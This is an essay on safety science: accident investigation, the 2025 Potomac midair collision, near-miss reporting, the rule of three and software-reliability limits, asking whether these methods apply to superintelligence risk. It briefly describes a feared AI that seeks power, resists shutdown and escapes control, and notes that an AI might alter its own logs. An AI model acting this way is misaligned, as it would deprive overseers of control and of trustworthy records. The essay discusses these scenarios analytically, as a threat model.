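# Safety science and AI systems that have no accident record

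## What safety science studies and what early AI risk researchers feared

Safety science is the study of how harm arises in engineered and organised systems and how to prevent it. It includes safety engineering, reliability engineering and human factors, which is the study of how people, tasks, machines and organisations work together. Its practitioners have learned much of what they know from accidents, near misses and long operating records. Between about 2000 and 2016, people at a few small institutes and on online forums worried that AI systems far more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe. Nobody had built such systems, so there was no record to learn from. Few safety scientists took part in work on this risk. This raises the questions of whether the methods of safety science can be applied to a machine that has never run, and whether the missing record kept safety scientists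 away.

### The industries that formed the field

People have worried about industrial safety since at least the start of the twentieth century, but rigorous engineering approaches to it mostly date from after the Second World War, according to Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). Several industries faced different safety problems at about the same time and developed different methods. Civil aviation had to persuade a sceptical public to fly. The US Atomic Energy Commission was publicly debating the safety of nuclear power. Chemical firms were running bigger plants with deadlier contents, and the Defense Department was developing ballistic missiles.

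Makers of commercial aircraft identify the hazards, trace them to components, and give each component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft stays within the regulator's limit on failures. Designers of nuclear plants put several independent barriers between the reactor and the public, so an accident happens only if there is a disturbance and both the protection system and the physical barriers fail. In the chemical industry, insurers shaped practice more than governments did, which is why people in the trade speak of "loss prevention". The industry has faced largely the same three kinds of hazard for many years: fire, explosion and toxic release.

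*Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, cites the Clapham Junction rail crash as a case where managers had failed to recognise and act on earlier failings. *From Safety to Safety Science* (Swuste and colleagues, 2022) traces 150 years of safety knowledge and shows how the crises of each period prompted new work. Leveson quotes Herman Dieckamp, president of the utility at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that suffered a meltdown in 1979. For Dieckamp, one of the accident's most significant lessons was that poor feedback from experience had helped make the plant vulnerable.

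Most of industry calls a system safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains the terms in this definition. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Acceptability is a value judgement that varies between sectors and draws on existing good practice. A system is safe only for a particular purpose and place, so engineers who move it elsewhere must reassess its safety.

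Safety is also sometimes defined more simply, as the absence of accidents. AHRQ's *What is safety science?*, a US health agency's summary of a paper on the discipline, starts from this definition, though the paper goes on to call for a broader treatment of uncertainty. Under this definition, a machine that has never run would be perfectly safe, because it has had no accidents. The definition by risk avoids this problem but requires an estimate of how likely the harm is, and it is not obvious how to make one for a machine that has never run.

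### A valve and some boiling water

A small example in the HSE workbook is enough to explain the basic terms. A plant has several valves that look the same, one of which releases boiling water. A worker turns the wrong one.

HSE defines a *hazard* as the potential to cause harm. An example is scalding water behind a valve that a tired person could easily mistake for the one next to it. The hazard exists before anyone touches the valve. Turning the wrong valve is an *incident*, an unwanted event in operation, whether or not it causes harm. The incident is a *near miss* if the water hits an empty floor and an *accident* if it hits a colleague.

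Definitions of "incident" vary. HSE uses the word only for events and conditions that hurt nobody. The international standard ISO 45001, whose definition appears in ERA's *Incident*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, includes both injuries and near misses. The wider definition is more useful because the same mistake with the same valve can lead to either. HSE says that the difference is often pure luck, and that investigating a near miss is just as valuable and much easier. The worker who wet the floor will probably admit that the valves look alike, but after a scalding, the same worker may say only that he has no idea how it happened.

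A system's *operating history* is how much it has been used, together with the failures recorded during that use. Both matter because if operators turn a valve the wrong way twice in a week, that points to a bad design, while the same two errors in twenty years may not.

### The people who worried about superintelligence

Early AI risk work took place mainly at two institutions and online. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of them, the Singularity Institute, in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern AI alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, back to his work. For some years the institute apparently planned to build AI as well as warn about its risks. In a critical comment under *What just happened*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalls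 a plan for a small team, possibly with a single philosopher, to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with goals that would be good for people.

The other main center of early AI risk research was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the institute. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and in the early years it had only three people on salary besides the director. The institute turned to AI gradually. Its first major project dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke.

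In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The chapter on AI grew into a research project and then into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). During this period the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held its first conference explicitly about AI, in January 2011, and hired two technical researchers on the subject. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* records that the institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years.

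Much of the argument took place on websites. FHI's circle started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and LessWrong later grew out of it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) dates this community's beginnings to the early 2000s and describes web forums as one of the places where it formed and still sustains itself. Besides AGI and existential risk, the paper finds two ideas at the community's core: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.

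Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Early AI risk researchers feared a superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of these tasks. Such a system would pursue goals, and its makers might fail to give it the goals they intended. In Fearnley and Habli's summary, the system might then seek power, resist shutdown and escape control, ending in human extinction or irreversible collapse. It could resist shutdown without malice, since being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal, whatever the goal was. It could also work exactly as built and still pursue something its makers never meant, and it would be better than they are at achieving its goals. Many of these researchers added that people would not get a second attempt at building it correctly.

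### One word, two meanings

People in the two fields mean slightly different things by "safety". Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, argue that in AI the word has undergone "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam coined for the way harm-related concepts widen over time. One of his examples is bullying. In the 1970s researchers used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at somebody weaker. Later they extended it to milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts, and to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning or the conduct of adults at work.

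Fearnley and Habli start from the safety-science definition and find that the meaning of safety has widened in AI in two directions. It has expanded downward to less severe harms, taking in mental and emotional wellbeing, whereas safety engineers had mostly counted death, physical injury and severe psychological damage. It has also expanded outward to two new subjects, systemic injustice and existential risk. As an example of the first, the UK government's AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

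They attribute much of this to the technology, since a chatbot can cause kinds of harm that a valve cannot. They take no position on whether the broader meaning of "safety" is progress. It pushes people to consider more of the ways a system can hurt somebody and to state which harms they mean. It has also caused disputes among researchers, and some observers think the word now covers too much. After the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

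Existential risk is slightly hard to place in this scheme. The death of everyone is harm to human health, and no safety engineer would call it out of scope. Fearnley and Habli reply, in effect, that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create anything of value, and that the risk is long-term and speculative. The first point adds a new kind of harm. The second point is about evidence and matters more here, because a safety engineer would recognise the harm but want to know what the estimate of its likelihood is based on.

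The baseline may also mislead anyone who reads it as history. Fearnley and Habli start from engineering, but the people who feared superintelligence seem to have started from that fear and taken up the word "safety" later. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an account by a founding research director of the UK institute, dates their adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015. The author thinks they wanted to make the fear of extinction more respectable by grouping it with humbler problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. If that is right, searching for "AI safety" in work from before 2015 will miss a good part of the early work.

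What counts as AI safety is still disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest account, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this account in tension with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk.

### The mismatch and the two claims inside it

Leveson explains that learning from past failures has worked for airliners and reactors because their basic designs change extremely slowly, so past accidents are a good guide to future ones. They became a worse guide when aircraft makers introduced new technology, even though the new aircraft still had crews, used runways and came under a regulator who had seen thousands of others. Fly-by-wire controls, which put a computer between the pilot and the control surfaces, and "glass cockpits", which replaced dials with screens, came with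 higher accident rates, and pilots began to make different types of errors.

A superintelligence would have differed greatly from every earlier machine, and in 2010 none had been built, so there were no operating hours or near misses to study. After a spill at an industrial plant, staff can clean up, write a report and paint a valve handle red so that it is easier to identify. Early AI risk researchers were describing a failure that would leave nobody able to write the report. They were reasoning about a system that had never run, without the past failures that safety scientists worked from. On this view, the two groups had nothing to say to each other, and it would be no surprise if they never met.

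That conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, about method, is that the tools of safety science had nothing to work on. Checking this claim requires asking what input each tool needs. An engineer estimating how often a pump fails needs data on past failures, but other methods may not. A single method that works without an accident record would disprove the claim, provided its results are also useful when applied to a superintelligence.

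The other, historical claim is that safety scientists stayed out of early AI risk research because AI systems had no accident record. Supporting it requires evidence from names, conferences and publications that they did stay out. It also requires some evidence that the missing record kept them away, rather than money, unfamiliarity with the people involved, doubt that such machines would ever exist, or never having heard of the subject.

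Whether safety engineering's tools could help with AI risk is a separate question from why safety engineers stayed away from it. An engineer in 2010 could have stayed away because they wrongly believed the work required accident data. It is also possible that the tools were useless, but that engineers stayed away because nobody had thought to ask for their help.

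## How accidents and operating records become safety rules

Incident-driven learning, which means deriving safety rules from past events, is the part of safety science that depends most on accidents. Each cycle begins when something goes wrong and people preserve the evidence. Investigators reconstruct what happened and why, then recommend a change, and a manufacturer or regulator alters the design or the rule. The system then goes back into use, which tests the change. A recommendation is only an informed guess until people have flown or worked under it for a long time without a similar accident.

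### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter while approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington. Both fell into the Potomac River, and all 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, voted on its findings a year later.

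The investigators had voice and data recorders from both aircraft, radar tracks, tower audio, video and interviews with the controllers. They split into 13 groups, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an account by the pilots' union, which took part. They still lost some evidence. The controllers had left the building before their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided to test them, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the board's chairwoman. They took drug tests 18 to 20 hours after the crash and never took alcohol tests. Nothing suggested that they had been drinking, but the board had no test results to rule it out.

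According to Homendy's testimony, a controller had asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33, a less-used runway whose approach path crossed a helicopter route along the river. He told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to that runway, but static drowned out the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot answered that he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a practice called visual separation. He was probably looking at another aeroplane in a cluster of lights. In the last twenty seconds the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction.

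The helicopter was also too high. The route had a ceiling of 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Every part of the altimeter system was within its permitted tolerance, but the small errors added up, and the crew's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low.

To reach their conclusions, investigators tested altimeters on other Black Hawks and watched approaching aircraft through night-vision goggles from a rooftop. Most of their first 15 findings rule out possible causes, including the weather and the engines. For some of the remaining factors, they could work out what would have happened otherwise. They simulated the flight with ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilot. With it, the jet's crew would have had an alert 59 seconds before the collision, instead of the roughly 20 seconds their actual equipment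 gave them. That equipment showed the helicopter's position on a cockpit display, but the spoken alert was only "Traffic, traffic", so the crew would have had to check the display before they knew where to look.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, rather than with the pilot who misidentified the jet. A helicopter flying at exactly the permitted height over the river's east bank would have passed about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33.

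NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 recommendations for the FAA and eight for the Army. The board can only recommend changes, so other bodies decide whether to make them. The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route from its charts in March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation. By May 2026 it had also ended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes near congested airports, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

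Progress on requiring ADS-B In has been slower. In November 2024, about two months before the crash, the FAA told the board that existing requirements were adequate. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the FAA had still not agreed to require the equipment, and that the board had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses. Francis records that a bill to require it failed in the House in February 2026. AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* describes an agreement in principle between House and Senate committee leaders in November 2026, with the military's obligations still unsettled.

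As flights continue, the FAA can tell whether the changes work without waiting for another collision. It can count how often helicopters and aeroplanes come close to each other and compare that with the rate before the crash.

### Twelve years of warnings

In the years before the fatal crash near Reagan National Airport (DCA), commercial aeroplanes and helicopters often flew close to each other there. Between October 2021 and December 2024, they came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month, according to ALXnow's *NTSB recommends permanent changes to DCA helicopter routes after fatal crash* (2025). In 85 of these encounters, they were within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. WFDD's *Plane Crash* reports 944,179 commercial operations at the airport over the same period, so there was roughly one close encounter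 for every 62 take-offs and landings.

A more specific warning had come in May 2013, when a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers in the tower formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members told investigators that they never heard why their superiors had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on pilots' charts as "hotspots", but the FAA refused because it used that word for hazards on the ground. In 2023 the FAA also turned down a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport, according to AP.

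Others also had some of the evidence. An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classed none of them as a near collision. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and the brigade involved had filed no reports of near collisions, so the Army did not know how often helicopters flew too high on the route. Investigators examined 523 helicopter flights along the relevant section and found that 260 had gone above the ceiling at some point.

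Homendy called the crash "100 percent preventable", but that is easier to say in hindsight. All 15,214 encounters had ended without a collision, so a busy manager could have taken them as evidence that visual separation worked. In testimony, Homendy used the phrase "normalization of deviance", which comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how people depart slightly from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had found it.

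A long record can therefore reassure people when it should alarm them. The case also shows that finding a hazard may take less data than one would think. The accident forced the FAA to act, but controllers had first proposed moving the route after a single near miss. Even before a helicopter had ever flown there, anyone who knew the route's ceiling and the angle at which jets descend to runway 33 could have calculated the 75-foot gap.

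### Near-miss reports and broken parts

Besides accident investigations, operating experience comes from confidential reports by people who nearly had an accident. The best-known reporting scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

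Under the NASA scheme, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report what went wrong in their own words. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and its analysts remove names before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA will generally not fine someone for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Like the HSE workbook's advice on near misses, the scheme relies on the observation that people talk more freely when nobody got hurt. Developers of AI incident databases have since borrowed from the scheme.

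A July 2015 report in NASA's database described a near miss in Washington between a helicopter and an aeroplane circling to runway 33. The jet that collided with a helicopter there in 2025 was making the same manoeuvre.

Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. Under one voluntary scheme, airline crews filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near one airport, while automatic tracking recorded hundreds of encounters a month. Many of the tracked encounters were probably routine, with pilots keeping apart by sight, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But people can only report what they notice, and helicopter crews often did not know they had set off a collision alarm in another cockpit.

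Engineers also collect failure data on components. If a type of pump has failed 12 times in three million hours of use, its failure rate is four per million hours. Engineers can combine the rates of many parts to estimate how often a whole system will fail. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

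The pumps may not fail independently. A flood could stop both, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how experts come to trust dangerous technologies, argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that regulators' reasoning about redundancy contains ambiguities that lead to imperfect predictions.

Component data is especially useful because it can exist before the system does. A new chemical plant has no operating history, but most of its valves and pumps are of types that have worked elsewhere for years. A superintelligence might also run on processors with known failure rates. But early AI risk researchers worried mainly about a machine that worked exactly as built and pursued the wrong goal, rather than about a broken processor. The Washington collision was similar in some ways. Investigators found no failure in the engines, structure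 or flight controls of either aircraft, so a table of component failures would not have helped anyone foresee it.

### Heinrich's triangle

Major accidents are rare, so it would be useful if people could learn how to prevent them by studying minor ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that they could. From more than 75,000 accident reports, he concluded that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich inferred that reducing the number of minor accidents at a firm would also reduce the number of major ones, and many safety managers worked on that assumption for decades.

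Heinrich's files have disappeared, so nobody can check his numbers, and the ratio varies greatly with the kind of work. In confined spaces, where a person who gets into trouble may suffocate, researchers have found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death.

A deeper objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Handrails and better boots reduce sprained ankles at a refinery but do not prevent explosions. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, its managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor indicator of whether a distillation tower might overflow. In a 2010 paper on the oil and gas industry, Anderson and Denkl argued that attention to minor injuries had helped stall the decline in deaths, even as minor accidents continued to fall.

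The near misses around Washington were warnings of the later collision because they had the same cause. Helicopters and jets kept coming close to each other in the same places for the same reasons, and one night two of them collided. It therefore makes little sense to ask in general whether minor events predict major ones. An investigator has to show that a particular near miss could have become the disaster if one or two things had gone differently, which requires some understanding of how the disaster would happen.

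### Why airliners rarely crash

Commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, or about one for every million miles flown, according to Downer's *Book Review*, which discusses Carl Macrae's study of airline safety. At that rate, there would now be more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, thinks the usual explanation for the improvement, that engineers became very good at testing and calculation, cannot fully account for it. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test a new aircraft for that long, and shorter tests provide little evidence about such rare events. Tests also differ from real life in ways that may or may not matter. For example, engineers fire dead birds into jet engines, but they still have to judge whether the birds and the conditions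 resemble those in service. Models depend on assumptions, and an engineer may not know which of them is false.

Downer concludes from this that it should be impossible to reach the near-perfect reliability that society demands of the most dangerous technologies. Jetliners nevertheless seem to reach it. His explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly them for so many hours that hidden flaws eventually cause failures. Investigators study those failures, and the next aircraft is similar enough for the lessons to apply. Leveson makes a related point about slow design change, but Downer goes further, because he thinks much of the reliability came from the crashes and could not have come from analysis beforehand.

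In 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost a large piece of its fuselage roof. Engineers had expected a crack in the skin to open a small flap and let the pressure out gently. Instead, many tiny fatigue cracks joined up and a whole section tore away. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the case to challenge the belief that every failure results from an error somebody could have foreseen. Engineers can reason well from the best knowledge of their time and still be wrong, because some of that knowledge is wrong, and they may find this out only when something fails.

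Other industries would find this hard to copy. The world has only a few hundred commercial power reactors, of many designs, and a serious accident at one of them can force a city to evacuate. The public kept flying through decades of crashes, but nobody would accept dozens of meltdowns while engineers learned to make reactors reliable. Downer therefore thinks people should be less confident about other technologies whose makers claim similar reliability.

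Flying has become safer over the long run even though aircraft have changed a great deal. Jets replaced propellers, computers came between the pilot and the controls, and carbon fibre replaced much of the metal. This history still fits Downer's account fairly well if new technology tends to bring new accidents before the rate falls again, and Leveson found higher accident rates with fly-by-wire controls and glass cockpits. Even a modest change can be lethal. Boeing added an automatic flight-control function to the 737 MAX, the latest version of a design from the 1960s, and 346 people died in two crashes less than five months apart.

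A more serious limitation of Downer's argument is that it is about proof. If he is right, nobody can show in advance that a radically new machine will fail less than once in a billion hours, but engineers may still be able to make the machine safer in advance and recognise a bad design. The 75-foot gap near Washington was a bad design that someone could have found with pencil and paper. Downer's argument therefore undermines any confident claim that a superintelligence is safe much more than it undermines the attempt to look for hazards.

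### Trial and error

Downer regards aviation's way of learning from crashes as a special case, but the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies normally become safer through trial and error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do harm, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them.

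Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense where a danger was well understood and the remedy fairly safe, as with most vaccines. Where the danger was speculative, he preferred trial and error. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and if they spend their money guarding against all of them, they will have less left to deal with those that do. They will also give up the benefits of whatever they forbid, some of which would have saved lives. He mainly opposed the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until they have shown it to be harmless. Since people discover many dangers only by trying things, he thought this rule would leave them more ignorant and in the end less safe.

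The standard objection to relying on trial and error is that it works only if people can tolerate the errors. The philosopher Robert Goodin raised this objection to nuclear power in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), arguing that trial and error suits only situations where mistakes are likely to be small and people can recognise them quickly. Bostrom applied the point to human extinction in a 2002 paper on existential risks, arguing that humanity could not learn from a mistake that wiped it out and so has to rely on foresight.

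This reply shows that trial and error fails for one kind of danger, but it does not address Wildavsky's complaint about speculation. Anyone who relies on foresight still has to decide which of many imaginable catastrophes to take seriously, with no record to help. People can learn from a dangerous technology's failures much as Wildavsky recommended, but only if small, survivable failures come before a catastrophic one.

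### What the process needs

Incident-driven learning works only when five conditions hold:

- Events occur. Airlines fly so much that even rare faults eventually appear.
- Someone survives to study them. Everybody aboard both aircraft died over the Potomac, but the investigators were on the ground.
- People keep the evidence. The Washington investigators had the recorders but no alcohol tests.
- Investigators can identify the causes. After the Aloha accident, this meant revising what engineers believed about fatigue cracks.
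- The next system resembles the last. Otherwise the lesson may not apply to it.

Even then, somebody with authority has to act, and near Washington that took almost twelve years and 67 deaths.

Superintelligence had no accident record in 2010. A new aircraft also has none before its first flight, but investigators can learn from any accidents that follow. They could not do this with superintelligence if its first serious failure killed everyone. Less capable AI systems could have accidents that people survive and study, but the lessons would apply to a much more capable system only if it failed in similar ways. Evidence might be easier to preserve than in aviation because a computer can log almost everything it does, unless the system can alter the log and has a reason to.

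## What can be inferred from a record with few accidents or none

A surgeon who has operated 300 times and one who qualified last week and has yet to operate can both truthfully say that no patient has died during one of their operations. Only the experienced surgeon's record is evidence that her operations are unlikely to be very dangerous. Superintelligence in 2010 was in the new surgeon's position, with no failures because there had been no trials.

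### The rule of three

Suppose that each operation has the same probability *p* of killing the patient, and that one death does not make another more or less likely. Each patient then survives with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* patients in a row survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long run of survivors would be very lucky. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which the chance of such luck falls to 5%:

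(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For the surgeon with 300 clean operations, it gives 3/300, or 1%. Her true death rate may be far lower, but if it were higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to doctors who read about a complication rate of zero or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. The paper uses it for more than 30 patients, because the approximation is worse for small numbers. With ten patients, the rule gives 30% and the exact answer is 26%.

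The same arithmetic applies to machines. To be 95% confident that a type of plant has a serious accident less than once in 10,000 years, a regulator needs about 30,000 plant-years without one, such as 300 plants running for a century. The standard for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so the regulator needs 3 billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

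The rule can mislead people who combine several bounds. Suppose a machine has ten parts, stops if any of them fails, and has run 300 times without a failure. Each part has a bound of 1%, so adding the bounds gives 10% for the machine. But the machine has also run 300 times without a failure, so its own bound is 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general criticism that each bound is deliberately pessimistic and the pessimism accumulates when people combine them.

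### One failure in a billion hours

A standard of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable, though it may sound absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But nobody can test a system for long enough to show that it meets the standard.

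In the same year, Butler and Finelli examined ways engineers might get around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used an even stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If engineers tested one copy of the system, they would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

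Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target once they had removed 23 bugs. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them early and are left with those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

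Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately and have the computer use the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But as with the two pumps in a flood, the failures may not be independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so when one team gets an input wrong, the others probably will too.

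A long test also would not settle whether the versions are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, engineers run the versions for 100 years and never see two fail together, but the true rate of joint failures could still be hundreds of times higher than the engineers calculated.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who knows nothing about a program and believes every failure rate is equally plausible. Once the program has run for a while without failing, the engineer should give it a 50% chance of running for as long again without a failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the engineer should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

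An engineer who already has some confidence in the program can claim more, but most of the claim then comes from that confidence. In one of their examples, the engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has at least a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. The engineer must have put that chance at 46% before the test began, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

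Besides testing, engineers can gain confidence in a system by keeping its design simple, changing it in small steps, or proving mathematically that a program matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini think all of these methods help, but found that even the combination fell well short of what the strictest standards require. For example, a proof may contain an error, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important.

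Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had let engineers simulate far more hours of operation, but the engineers then had to trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that other writers said they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never done so, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

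One solution is to rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines from around 1991, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that had to be safer than that also needed separate safety mechanisms.

Testing is much better at revealing a high failure rate than at confirming a very low one. A system that fails on average once in 100 runs has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300, so a few weeks of tests could reveal the problem. But if a failure could kill everyone, people would presumably want its probability to be extremely low, and such low probabilities are the hardest to confirm by testing.

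### Driverless cars

Even a much less demanding standard can require a great deal of testing. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

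That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars did kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers do, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations.

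Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a driverless car matches human drivers on injuries. Inferring deaths from injuries would repeat Heinrich's inference, and it could mislead because a driverless car might be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions but occasionally fail to see a lorry.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. It may be impossible to measure driverless cars' safety until many of them are on public roads. Putting them there early might help them improve faster and save more lives, but a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

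All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini making this point about the RAND study, whose conclusion he considers correct. Driverless fleets have grown a lot since 2016, but their makers keep changing the software. Miles driven by last year's version count as evidence about this year's only if the changes did not introduce a new way to crash.

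### When there have been no trials

The rule of three gives no answer for a surgeon who has never operated, because it would mean dividing by zero. The equation behind it still works. When *n* is 0, (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 1 whatever the value of *p*, so a superb surgeon and a terrible one would have the same empty record, and that record doesn't rule out any value of *p*.

Somebody who needs a number anyway has to begin with a *prior*, meaning a belief about the failure rate from before any trials. Statisticians often write such a belief as a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. These act roughly like counts of failures and successes that the person has already seen, and the estimated chance of failure is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* real trials without a failure, the estimate becomes

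*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

Consider two people with different priors. One uses Beta(1,1), which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The other uses Beta(1,99), which reflects a belief that failures are rare. Their estimates of the chance that the next trial fails are as follows:

| Trials without failure | Starting from Beta(1,1) | Starting from Beta(1,99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
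| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |

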